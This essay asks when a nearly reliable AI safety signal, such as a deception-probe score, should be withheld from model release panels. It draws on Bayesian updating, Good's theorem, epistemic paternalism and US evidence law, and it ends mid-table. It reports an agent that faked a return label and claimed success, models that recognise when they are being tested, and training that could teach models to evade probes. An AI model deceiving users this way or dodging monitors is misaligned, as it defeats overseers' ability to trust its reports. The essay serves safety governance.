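# When to withhold a nearly reliable safety signal from decision makers

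## What a nearly reliable safety signal is, and what withholding it means

A safety signal is a measured result that raises or lowers the probability that an AI system is dangerous. AI developers collect many such results before they launch a new system, and someone must then decide how to respond. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a system needs. The group can recommend a launch, or it can ask for more testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership approves or rejects the recommendation and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, a single Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and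 Claude Mythos 5 explains. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general launch of Claude Mythos Preview because its capabilities had grown so much, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Suppose a release panel of this kind is about to decide whether to release a new model. The other test results look fine, but a member of the technical staff also has a high score from a deception probe, a type of probe that is right most of the time. The panel's members know little about how probes fail, and the staff expect them to discuss nothing else once they see the score. Should the panel see it? More generally, when should a company or regulator withhold a nearly reliable signal from decision makers, when should it show them the signal, and when should it control how and when they see it?

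### Probes and evaluations

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score. Researchers build one by labelling a set of examples (honest and deceptive answers, say), running them through the model, recording the activations and fitting a simple statistical model that separates the two groups. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google has since put into its Gemini models. An operator chooses a cut-off, and only a score above it counts as a flag. Probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations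 anyway. They are also fast enough to score every token while the model is still writing, so an operator can intervene partway through a harmful answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) addresses this use. A release panel would more likely get a summary of scores over many test conversations.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people manage to do with the model's help. In *AgentDecept*, a recent test of outputs, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday computer tasks under various kinds of pressure and checked each model's report to its user against the record of what it had done. In one task, the model had to return a cabinet ordered from Amazon and forward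 the email with the return label to the user's friend, but the label attachment was unreadable. One model told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label" text file, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The dishonest run scored higher on task completion, so a panel that saw only completion scores would have wrongly ranked it above the honest one.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers use evaluations to make decisions. The developer lists the ways a system could cause harm, designs proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, tries to get the model to do them, and holds back the release if the model succeeds. Proxies are unavoidable because testsing some risks directly, such as bioweapons, would mean carrying out an attack. But a model's failure at the proxy is evidence of safety only if a model that fails the proxy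 would also fail at the real task, and only if the testers got the best performance they could from the model. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company compares proxy results with preset performance levels and then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The panel therefore receives an evaluation result as one item among several, and would receive the probe score the same way.

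### What a flag is worth

Three numbers determine how much a flag should change anyone's mind. The hit rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of dangerous cases that the signal flags. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. The base rate is the probability of danger before anyone sees the signal.

Take a probe with a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a panel that puts the probability of danger at 10% on everything else it knows. Out of 1,000 systems like the one before the panel, the results would on average look like this:

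| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Clear | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged systems, 90 are dangerous, so a flag raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 67%. Of the 865 systems with a clear result, 10 are dangerous, so a clear result lowers that probability to about 1.2%. The probe classifies 945 of the 1,000 systems correctly, but a third of its flags are false alarms.

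If the base rate is instead 1% and the probe stays the same, 100 out of 10,000 systems are dangerous. The probe flags 90 of them, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 90 of the 585 flagged systems, or about 15%, are dangerous. The probability that a flagged system is dangerous therefore depends on the base rate, which the panel has to estimate because a new kind of AI system has no long record of past cases.

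The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. It separates what the signal contributes from what the panel already believed. For a flag from this probe the ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and for a clear result it is 0.10 / 0.95, or roughly 1 to 9.5. To update, the panel converts the base rate to odds and multiplies by the ratio. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which a flag raises to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. This is the 67% from the table. A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, which a flag raises to 18 to 99, or 15%.

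Someone overweights a signal when they change their belief or decision more than the likelihood ratio warrants, and underweights it when they change it less. A panel member might hear that the probe catches 90% of dangerous systems and conclude that this flagged system is 90% likely to be dangerous. The panel member would be overweighting the flag by moving the odds of danger from 1:9 to 9:1, as if the likelihood ratio were 81 instead of 18. A colleague who distrusts probes and stays at 10% after the flag is underweighting it.

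Whether such a mistake matters depends on the panel's decision threshold, the probability of danger above which it would restrict or delay the system. The threshold depends on how harmful a wrong release and a wrong delay would be. Suppose it is 20%. If the base rate is 10%, the panel would release the system without a probe result, but a flag raises the probability of danger to 67% and rightly stops the release. Misreading the flag as 90% leads to the same decision. If the base rate is 1%, a flag raises the probability to only 15%, so the release should go ahead, but a panel that misreads the flag as 90% will block a system that is probably safe.

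Lowering the cut-off on the probe's own score catches more dangerous cases but produces more false alarms, so "90% and 5%" describes the probe at only one cut-off. Researchers often avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

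A monitor with a high AUROC can have a very poor hit rate at a strict cut-off. If 95 of 100 safe cases score below every dangerous case and the other 5 score above every dangerous case, the AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on at most 4% of safe cases will catch nothing, because any cut-off low enough to flag one dangerous case also flags those five safe ones. Real results are usually less extreme, though Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught only 64% of positive cases at a cut-off meant to allow 5% false alarms. A panel member who took 0.957 to mean "right 96% of the time" would be badly misled. Some researchers have good reason to prefer AUROC. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for example, studied how a model represents different kinds of lie and left strict false positive limits to later work.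 But a panel that has to act on one case needs the hit rate and false positive rate at the cut-off that produced the flag.

It also needs to know whether the false positive rate applies to a single check or to a whole round of testing. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a safe system goes through ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. So "the probe fired during testing" may be weak evidence, even if the probe has a low false positive rate, when the testers ran it many times.

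### Two grounds for withholding

Someone might want to keep the probe score from the panel because they think the signal is less reliable than its stated figures, or because they accept the figures but think the panel will misuse the signal. People confuse these two reasons but shouldn't, because the remedies differ.

The stated figures, a 90% hit rate and a 5% false positive rate, came from some set of test cases that the new system may not resemble. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that deception probes sometimes fire on honest answers and that different kinds of deception call for different probes. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Testers then can't be sure how a model would behave when it thinks nobody is watching, as an AI safety tester explained in Axios' *The people testing AI for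 danger can't keep up* (2026). If the probe's true hit rate on the new system were 60% and its false positive rate 20%, the likelihood ratio for a flag would be 3. At a base rate of 10%, a flag should then raise the panel's estimate to 25%, rather than the 67% implied by the stated figures, and a clear result should lower it to about 5% rather than 1.2%. Even a panel that reasoned perfectly from the stated figures would reach the wrong estimates. The obvious remedy is to measure again or correct the stated figures. Doubt about the figures is a weaker reason to withhold the signal, except perhaps where nobody can say even roughly what the right figures are.

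Expected misuse is the claim that the panel will use the result badly even though the 90% and 5% figures are accurate. Its members may overweight a flag, as described above, or anchor their own later estimates on the number. They may also see a clear result and skip the long report from the experts who spent weeks trying to make the model misbehave. This last effect is called displacement, where a signal crowds out better evidence that the panel would otherwise have used. An ideal reasoner would lose nothing, on average, by seeing the score, but for people who misuse it, the value of the information (the expected improvement in their decision from seeing it) can be negative. Because the figures are already accurate, improving them won't necessarily help.

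One way to tell the two worries apart is to ask whether the objection would remain if everyone knew the stated error rates were correct. If it would, further tests of the probe will not settle it, and the relevant evidence comes from studies of how jurors, doctors and other decision makers handle such signals. Both worries can apply to the same score.

### Withholding from whom

A gatekeeper is whoever controls whether a signal reaches the decision maker, such as a company's safety team, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Withholding, in the strict sense, means keeping the signal from the person or panel that decides whether to train, release, restrict or approve a system, even if others see it. Selective disclosure means showing a signal in some cases and withholding it in others, by a rule fixed beforehand. It does not include cases where a gatekeeper looks at the result and then decides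 whether to pass it on.

Keeping a result from the public raises other issues. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, but only where this is safe, since the details could alert malicious actors to new ways of causing harm. That risk is no reason to keep anything from a panel bound to secrecy. Secrecy still disadvantages outsiders, however. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic published figures on how often Claude Mythos 5.2 treated an audit as a test but little on how far this changed its behaviour, so readers don't know how much to discount the company's reassurances. Anthropic's own decision makers may or may not know more.

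Developers may also withhold a signal from the people who train the model, or from the training process itself. If training rewards a model for low scores on a deception probe, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later training of Mythos 5 but never used the scores directly as a training signal. Staff did review the most worrying transcripts, and they sometimes fixed training problems the probes had revealed. A stricter rule would withhold the scores from training staff too, because staff who try several versions of a model and keep the one with the best score also select, though more weakly, for deception the probe misses. Both rules protect the signal's reliability, which is, if anything, a reason to show it to a release panel rather than hide it.

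People take three positions on whether the panel itself should see these signals. Some would show it every signal along with its error rates, since members can discount a doubtful result but can't use one they never hear of. Others would have the gatekeeper withhold signals that the panel will predictably misuse, much as a judge keeps some relevant evidence from a jury. A third group would let the panel see the score only under controlled conditions, for instance after each member has written down a judgement based on the rest of the evidence.

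## The case for showing every signal

The case for showing the panel every signal can start from a theorem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who updates on it correctly and then chooses correctly. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. So if a probe score is free to look at, a panel that reasons correctly can expect to do at least as well by looking at it as by ignoring it.

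*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Suppose you want to bet on the horse Eclipse. You can work out its chance of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, or given that fact plus everything else you know. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so it isn't obvious why you should use the second when you bet. Good's answer was that betting on the fuller evidence has an expected payoff at least as high. He also covered evidence that people already hold, by treating consulting a record as an observation. This matters for the release panel because the probe score is already in the staff's files. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in the 1920s but never published it, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

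### The proof, with the probe as an example

Take the 90%/5% probe again, at a base rate of 10%. Suppose that holding back a safe model costs 5, releasing a dangerous one costs 100, and a correct decision costs nothing. The units are arbitrary. Over 1,000 systems, the costs of each choice would on average be:

| | Flag | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 45 × 5 = 225 | 855 × 5 = 4,275 | 4,500 |
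| Release | 90 × 100 = 9,000 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10,000 |

Without the probe, the panel can't tell which column a system is in, so it has to choose one row for all of them. The row with the lower loss is "hold", at 4,500 in total or 4.5 per system. With the probe, the panel can choose the row with the lower loss in each column. It holds the flagged systems and releases the others, for a total loss of 1,225, or 1.225 per system. Choosing column by column never leads to a higher loss than choosing a single row, because the panel can always pick the same row in both columns.

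Good's proof is the same argument in general form. Call the hypotheses Hᵢ (here "dangerous" and "safe"), the available acts Aⱼ, the possible results Eₖ, and the utility of act Aⱼ under hypothesis Hᵢ uᵢⱼ. Someone who chooses now picks the act with the highest expected utility, which gives them

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Someone who looks first will see result Eₖ with probability P(Eₖ), update to P(Hᵢ | Eₖ), and pick the best act for that result. Before looking, they can therefore expect

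Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

By Bayes' theorem, P(Eₖ) P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) equals P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), so the value of looking first is

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Under each hypothesis the probabilities of the results add up to 1, which means that the value of choosing now is also

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

The last two expressions differ only in the order of "max" and "Σₖ". Choosing the best act for each result and then summing gives at least as much as summing first and then choosing one act for all results. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result.

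With these costs, the panel's decision threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. If the base rate is above about 32%, the probability stays above the threshold even after a clear result. If the base rate is below about 0.3%, it stays below the threshold even after a flag. In both cases the probe can't change the decision, so it has no value but does no harm. At a base rate of 10%, it saves 3.275 per system.

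All of this saving comes from the clear results. The panel would have held every system anyway, so flags don't change its decisions, while clear results lead it to release 855 safe systems along with 10 dangerous ones. A deception probe is useful to a cautious panel because it can justify a release, although people tend to think of it as an alarm. The saving therefore depends heavily on the 90% hit rate being right.

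### Comparing one signal with another

Good's theorem compares having a signal with having none. In papers from 1951 and 1953, the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one signal, which he called an "experiment", is better than another for every decision maker. In his ordering, one experiment is at least as informative as another if someone who saw only the first one's results could imitate the second by adding random noise to them.

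Suppose a clerk reverses one in ten of the 90%/5% probe's results at random before passing them to the panel. The panel now has a signal with a hit rate of 82% and a false positive rate of 14%. The clerk could do this without knowing which systems are dangerous, so the original results are at least as informative as the scrambled ones. Blackwell proved that one experiment's results can be scrambled into another's in this way exactly when every correct reasoner, with any base rate and any costs, does at least as well with the first experiment as with the second.

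Throwing a result away is the extreme case of adding noise, so "no signal" ranks lowest in the ordering. A summary also ranks below what it summarizes. The staff compute "flag" or "clear" from the probe's score, so an ideal panel would do at least as well with the score itself.

Many pairs of experiments have no ranking. At the costs above, a second probe with a hit rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 30% leads to an expected cost of 1.45 per system, which is worse than the first probe's 1.225. But if releasing a dangerous model cost 1,000 instead of 100, the second probe would be much better, at 2.35 against 4.5. The first probe misses so many dangerous systems that the panel would have to ignore its clear results and hold everything. A gatekeeper who wants to pass on only the better probe's result therefore has to know how the panel weighs its costs. Passing on both results removes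 that requirement, because an ideal panel does at least as well with both as with either one, whatever the stakes.

### Bentham against exclusion

The philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham made a similar argument about courts more than a century before Good. English law then barred whole classes of witnesses from testifying. Bentham thought the direct purpose of legal procedure was "rectitude of decision", the correct application of good law to true facts. According to Twining (2019), in *Bentham's Theory of Evidence*, he held that no binding rule of evidence could serve this purpose. A rule that excludes a whole category of evidence will always keep out some items that would have helped. Lee (2025), in *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding*, writes that Bentham equated excluding probative evidence with excluding justice.

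Bentham did allow exceptions. The chapter headings in his *The Works, Volume VI* (1843) list delay, expense and "vexation" (roughly, the burden on the people involved) as grounds that can sometimes justify excluding evidence. He put avoiding deception among the grounds that never can, whether the danger came from a witness's feeble mind, personal interest or dishonesty, and called exclusion "a False Security against Deception". In the terms of Good's theorem, Bentham accepted that evidence is sometimes not free, but not that a court should refuse to hear it because it might believe too much of it.

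His alternative was to admit the suspicious evidence with safeguards. The person presenting it would declare that they believed it, the judge would have a code of instructions on how to weigh evidence, and the court would keep a record of cases in which it had received suspicious evidence. In Twining's account, the instructions were to be "addressed to the understanding" and would not bind the judge. A release panel could use similar safeguards. The staff who built the probe would say how they interpret the score and attach its error rates and known failures, and the company would keep a log of past flags and what each turned out to mean. The log could eventually give the panel some of the track record it lacks when estimating a base rate.

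Bentham also charged that rules excluding evidence mainly served attorneys who were skilled at gaming the system, according to Haack's (2013) summary in *Problems and Projects in the Theory (and Practice) of Evidence Law*. A gatekeeper who wants a launch to go ahead could have a similar interest in withholding an unfavorable score.

Court cases differ from decisions about releasing a model, and some of the differences favour disclosure. Bentham mocked procedural protections for defendants as "the foxhunter's reason", comparing them to the head start a hunter gives a fox. Many lawyers would answer that defendants have rights that justify some loss of accuracy. A company seeking to release a model has a weaker claim to such protection, so more of the case for withholding a signal has to rest on accuracy alone.

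Modern law still presumes that relevant evidence is admissible, though with many exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes one influential test, under which evidence is relevant if its likelihood ratio is not 1:1. A flag from the example probe has a ratio of 18, so it passes easily. Under this presumption, anyone who wanted to withhold the flag from the panel would have to give a reason.

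### The present-day case

The recent arguments about AI mostly concern what companies and evaluators should publish or report to governments, so only some of them apply to a panel inside a company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigations of AI companies should aim for "evidence transparency", publishing as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators aren't lying, but they could use the evidence to form their own views on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators' judgement.

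Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies would learn what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves. Sharing such detail privately is socially and legally difficult, so they mostly learn about each other's work from public documents.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards. They stand to lose as much as anyone from a catastrophe but gain less from moving fast, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
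- Outsiders could evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company can get away with hiring a friendly one.

She admits that redactions and limited staff time make full transparency impossible. METR, the evaluation group where she works, published an appendix on the methods of one investigation but withheld the prompts and code.

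Competitors and outside scientists benefit only if the signals are published, and a company could show a panel every signal without publishing any. Checking the evaluators also matters inside a company. If the safety staff tell the panel only that they judge the risk acceptable, the panel can't tell whether they were careful.

Cotra also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment tests. A gatekeeper who says a panel will give a score too much weight needs some idea of how much it deserves, and for many of these signals nobody has a good estimate. Since that includes the panel, the argument is a better reason to distrust gatekeepers than to trust panels.

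A proposal from the research organization FAR.AI shows how withholding one result can make another misleading. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want companies to test each model both before and after they add safeguards. The version without safeguards refuses nothing, so testing it shows roughly what harm an attacker could do by getting around the safeguards or stealing the model. Testing the version with safeguards shows how well they stop dangerous requests. The four possible combinations have different implications:

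| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capabilities found** | Probably safe to release, even with weights that anyone can download | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model |
| **Dangerous capabilities found** | May be safe if users reach it only through the company's servers, with restrictions | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards are stronger |

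A panel that knows only how often a model refuses dangerous requests might approve a downloadable release because the model refuses them, even though users could then remove the safeguards. It might also block a model that often complies but can't do much damage. A gatekeeper who considered the refusal result alone could reasonably call it misleading and withhold it, but it would be better to also show the panel how much damage the model could do.

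When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the leading companies in early 2025, few reported capability results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Google had reported results only with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, although customers could easily remove the safeguards by fine-tuning versions of that model. The proposal would require companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies, using standardized methods, and would set minimum standards for what they tell the public.

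Government evaluators have since given similar advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) for an international network of AI evaluators, recommends maximum transparency as the default. Evaluators should at least report what the test was for, how they ran it, which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest. In the post's example, a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87 may therefore be no better, but a decision maker who saw only the two scores could easily think it was.

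ISED does recommend withholding dangerous test data, attack methods, and test questions that might end up in a later model's training data. These are mostly details of how the test works, and ISED recommends withholding them because people might abuse them or the test might stop working. When an honest reader might misinterpret a result, ISED instead recommends adding information, such as confidence intervals and caveats.

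### What the theorem assumes

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without conditions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, identifies several assumptions that the proof uses but does not state. Four conditions matter for a release panel.

One argument for showing the score is that reading it takes only a moment. Discussing it may take up a whole meeting, though, so opponents who worry about displacement can object that it uses up the panel's attention. Bentham would have recognized this objection as an argument from delay and expense.

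The case for showing every signal assumes that the decision maker updates correctly on the evidence and then chooses the best option. Skyrms imagines two people who don't. One is a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The other is a "compulsive loser" who updates perfectly and then picks the worst option. Neither has reason to want free evidence. To update correctly, the decision maker must also use the right error rates for the signal.

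The proof assumes **a single decision maker** who sees the result, updates and acts. A real panel has several members who influence one another, and people outside the panel may change their behaviour once they know what it will see.

**Reading a finished probe score does not change the model.** Skyrms's example of a test that does change what it measures comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and proves that it is dry by lighting it. Training the model against the probe also changes the model, and staff who know that the panel will judge them on the score may be tempted to do something close to that.

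Opponents of full disclosure, whether they would withhold a signal or control its timing, mainly deny that the panel will update correctly. Someone who updates correctly multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and the order doesn't affect the result, provided each ratio accounts for the evidence already counted. So if the panel's conclusion depends on whether it sees the score before or after the rest of the evidence, the panel isn't updating correctly.

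Skyrms's generalization extends Good's theorem to evidence that makes something more probable but never certain, as long as people regard their coming change of belief as genuine learning. Roughly, if they suppose that they will end up 90% sure of danger, they must now think that danger would be 90% likely in that case. A panel that trusts its own judgment meets this condition. But a gatekeeper may know that the panel takes every flag from the example probe to mean a 90% chance of danger when the right figure is 67%, and so regard the panel's change of belief as partly a mistake. The theorem therefore explains why a confident panel will ask for every signal, but a gatekeeper who expects the panel to misread a signal can accept the theorem and still withhold that signal.

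### Training and context instead of silence

Defenders of disclosure can reply that a predictable mistake can be corrected. If the gatekeeper knows that the panel will read a flag as a 90% chance of danger, it can tell them in advance that only 90 out of every 135 flagged systems are dangerous. Such a warning is a modern version of Bentham's code of instructions, and ISED's list of caveats has the same purpose. A release panel is also better suited to instruction than a jury, because its members can serve for years, practise on past cases and find out later how their decisions turned out.

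They can also point out that overweighting a signal often leaves the decision unchanged. In the worked example, this holds for both clear results and flags. A panel so nervous that it holds every system whatever the probe shows incurs a loss of 4.5 per system, the same as if it had never seen the probe. To do worse, it would have to release flagged systems. But the example leaves out any other evidence about the particular system, and a clear result could do real harm if it led the panel to ignore a strong warning from another source.

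Lee doubts that we can take better reasoning for granted, because reasoning without rules often amplifies bias when it is supposed to correct itself. She sees this as a blind spot in Bentham's approach. Instructions might not fix the problem, but defenders of disclosure can still ask gatekeepers to try them before withholding anything. Showing the panel a score lets the company improve its explanation if the panel misreads it, and gives the panel a chance to learn how to use the score. That argument is weaker when a single mistake is irreversible, as it may be when a company publishes a model's weights.

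## The case for withholding: epistemic paternalism and the rules of evidence

Good's theorem is about the evidence people use for their own decisions. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether anything similar holds when one person controls the evidence that another will see, and concluded that it doesn't. He argued that a gatekeeper may withhold relevant evidence from people, without asking them, if that makes them more likely to believe the truth. He called this epistemic paternalism. His examples included health classes that don't give "equal time to drug pushers" and judges who keep evidence from juries.

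In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson states the principle precisely. When one person is about to form a belief about a question and another controls the evidence, the controller sometimes need not share everything relevant, because withholding some of it makes the first person more likely to get the answer right. This permission covers only some cases, so the controller still has to show that the case at hand is one of them.

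Overweighting alone isn't enough. Take the panel that reads every flag from the 90%/5% probe as a 90% chance of danger. At a base rate of 10% the right figure is 67%, so a panel that sees the flag ends up 23 points too high. If it never sees the flag it stays at 10%, which is 57 points too low. At a base rate of 1% the right figure is 15%, and the panel is 75 points too high with the flag but only 14 too low without it. The panel makes the same mistake in both cases, but Goldman's principle permits withholding the flag only when the base rate is 1%. (The panel would lose little by missing the clear results too, since at that base rate a clear result only moves the probability from 1% to about 0.1%.)

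Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the idea in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). He argues that we can't rely on people to correct themselves, mainly because they are overconfident. They readily agree that others are biased but think their own judgement is fine, so those who most need a restriction are unlikely to volunteer for it. If he is right, a panel's trust in its own ability to use every signal well is a weak reason to give it every signal.

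Ahlstrom-Vij gave two conditions that together justify an interference. The first puts the burden of proof on the person interfering, who needs good evidence that those affected will judge better and none will judge worse. The second, which Jackson calls the alignment condition, is that the epistemic reasons and the other reasons must agree, for instance by both permitting the interference. Suppose a safety team dislikes a planned launch and hides a reassuring probe result to keep the panel nervous. The team may have a good practical reason, but it is making the panel's beliefs less accurate, so the alignment condition fails. It also fails when a product team hides a flag it knows to be sound.

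### Whose good, and with whose consent

Jackson thinks Goldman's definition of epistemic paternalism is too narrow. People can also interfere with someone's inquiry by giving them information they don't want, influencing how they weigh evidence, or controlling the order in which they receive it. The definition she finds most promising is intentional and significant interference with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. On this definition, a gatekeeper who makes panel members write down a judgement before they see the score may be acting paternalistically. Giving them slanted instructions about how to read the score might also qualify. Jackson leaves open how significant an interference has to be.

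Consent can matter more here than in a courtroom. The rules of evidence are set before jurors arrive, but a release panel could agree in advance not to see a certain kind of score, much as scientists agree to run a blinded trial. If the members agree, withholding the score isn't paternalistic. Asking them and then overruling them doesn't count as consent, and Jackson rejects definitions of paternalism that require only a failure to consult.

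The condition "for their own epistemic good" is harder to meet. Jackson points out that a judge who excludes evidence cares mainly about convicting the guilty and freeing the innocent. If false beliefs led the jury to better verdicts, the judge would probably stop caring whether the jurors believed the truth. People rarely interfere purely to improve another person's beliefs, and Jackson's best examples come from teaching quantum mechanics or metaphysics.

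A safety team would likewise withhold a probe score to protect the public from a bad release or to spare the company a needless delay. This weakens the common complaint that paternalism denies people information they have a right to. A patient has a personal claim to know their diagnosis because it is their life, but a panel member, like a juror, decides on other people's behalf. It is hard to see what personal right they have to a score that makes them decide worse. The remaining complaint is that the gatekeeper may be wrong about which scores make panel members decide worse.

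### Frye, Daubert and Rule 403

American courts have spent a century working out when to keep scientific evidence from a jury, starting with *Frye v. United States* (1923). In that case, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a murder defendant use the result of a deception test based on blood pressure, a forerunner of the polygraph. The court held that scientific evidence must first gain general acceptance among experts in its field. Federal and state courts uniformly used this standard to exclude polygraph results until the 1990s, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Scheffer* (reprinted in American Polygraph Association, 1998).

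In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the *Frye* test of general acceptance. Judges now have to decide for themselves whether expert evidence is relevant and reliable. They can ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs. General acceptance still counts, but a method can pass without it. The standard is now in Federal Rule 702. Testimony must help the "trier of fact" (the jury, or the judge if there is no jury), rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has explicitly required whoever offers the evidence to show that it more likely than not meets all four requirements. Many courts had been leaving doubts about this for the jury to weigh.

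Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence, even if it is reliable, when its probative value (how much it helps settle a disputed fact) is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will mislead the jury, create unfair prejudice, confuse the issues or waste time. For example, a judge may exclude an accurate but gruesome photograph of a victim if the injuries aren't in dispute and the picture would mostly make the jurors angry.

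These rules match the two grounds for withholding a probe score. Doubt about the stated 90% and 5% rates belongs under Rule 702, and the worry that the panel will misuse a correct score belongs under Rule 403. The test for telling the two worries apart also works in court. If everyone knew that the error rates were right for this system, most objections under Rule 702 would disappear, but an objection under Rule 403 would not weaken. Rule 403 also mentions wasted time, which covers part of the worry about displacement.

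Rule 702 puts the burden of proof on the person offering the evidence, who has to show that it is reliable, while Rule 403 puts it on the person objecting, who has to show that the evidence's danger *substantially* outweighs its value. Under Rule 403, then, evidence comes in when the balance is close. A company that borrowed both rules would make the probe's builders defend its error rates and make the gatekeeper prove that there is good reason to expect misuse.

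### United States v. Scheffer

Edward Scheffer was an airman at March Air Force Base in California. In March 1992 he volunteered as an informant in drug investigations for the Air Force Office of Special Investigations. The office told him it would test him from time to time. In early April he gave a urine sample, and three days later, before the result was known, he took a polygraph test. During the polygraph he denied having used illegal drugs since joining the Air Force, and the examiner concluded that the test "indicated no deception".

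On April 30 Scheffer disappeared from the base. An Iowa state patrolman arrested him 13 days later after a routine traffic stop. The urine sample contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial he testified that he had never knowingly taken the drug and must have swallowed it without realizing it. The prosecution attacked his credibility, and he asked to introduce the polygraph result to support his testimony.

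Military Rule of Evidence 707 blocked him. The President had adopted it in 1991, after the military's highest court ruled that defendants could at least try to show that a favourable result was admissible. The rule bars polygraph results and examiners' opinions. It also bars any mention that someone took, refused or offered to take a polygraph test, so the members of a court-martial can't infer anything from silence. Companies could easily overlook this detail. If a gatekeeper passes on flags but withholds clear results, a panel that knows the probe has run will infer from silence that the result was clear.

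The military judge refused the request. He thought the members might give the examiner's testimony undue weight and that arguments about it could take too much time. The court-martial convicted Scheffer on all charges, which also included being absent without leave and writing 17 bad checks. It sentenced him to 30 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. One appeals court upheld the conviction, but the next reversed it by three votes to two, holding that a complete bar on such testimony violated his constitutional right to present a defence. The Supreme Court then reversed that decision by eight votes to one.

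Justice Clarence Thomas, writing the main opinion, explained that rule makers may exclude evidence unless the exclusion is arbitrary or out of proportion to its purpose, and that courts have struck down exclusions only when they damaged a weighty interest of the accused. He said Rule 707 was meant to keep out unreliable evidence, protect the jury's role in judging who is truthful, and avoid side disputes about the test itself. Eight justices accepted his reasoning about reliability, but only four, including Thomas, supported the parts about the jury's role and side disputes.

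The reliability argument rested on how much the experts disagreed about the test's accuracy. The table shows how a passed test would change the probability that Scheffer was telling the truth, at several of the accuracy figures the justices cited. It assumes that the members, knowing about the urine sample, put that probability at 20% before learning the test result, and that the test is equally accurate for honest people and liars.

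| Accuracy | Where the figure came from | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability he was truthful after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Critics of the polygraph, cited by Thomas | 1 | 20% |
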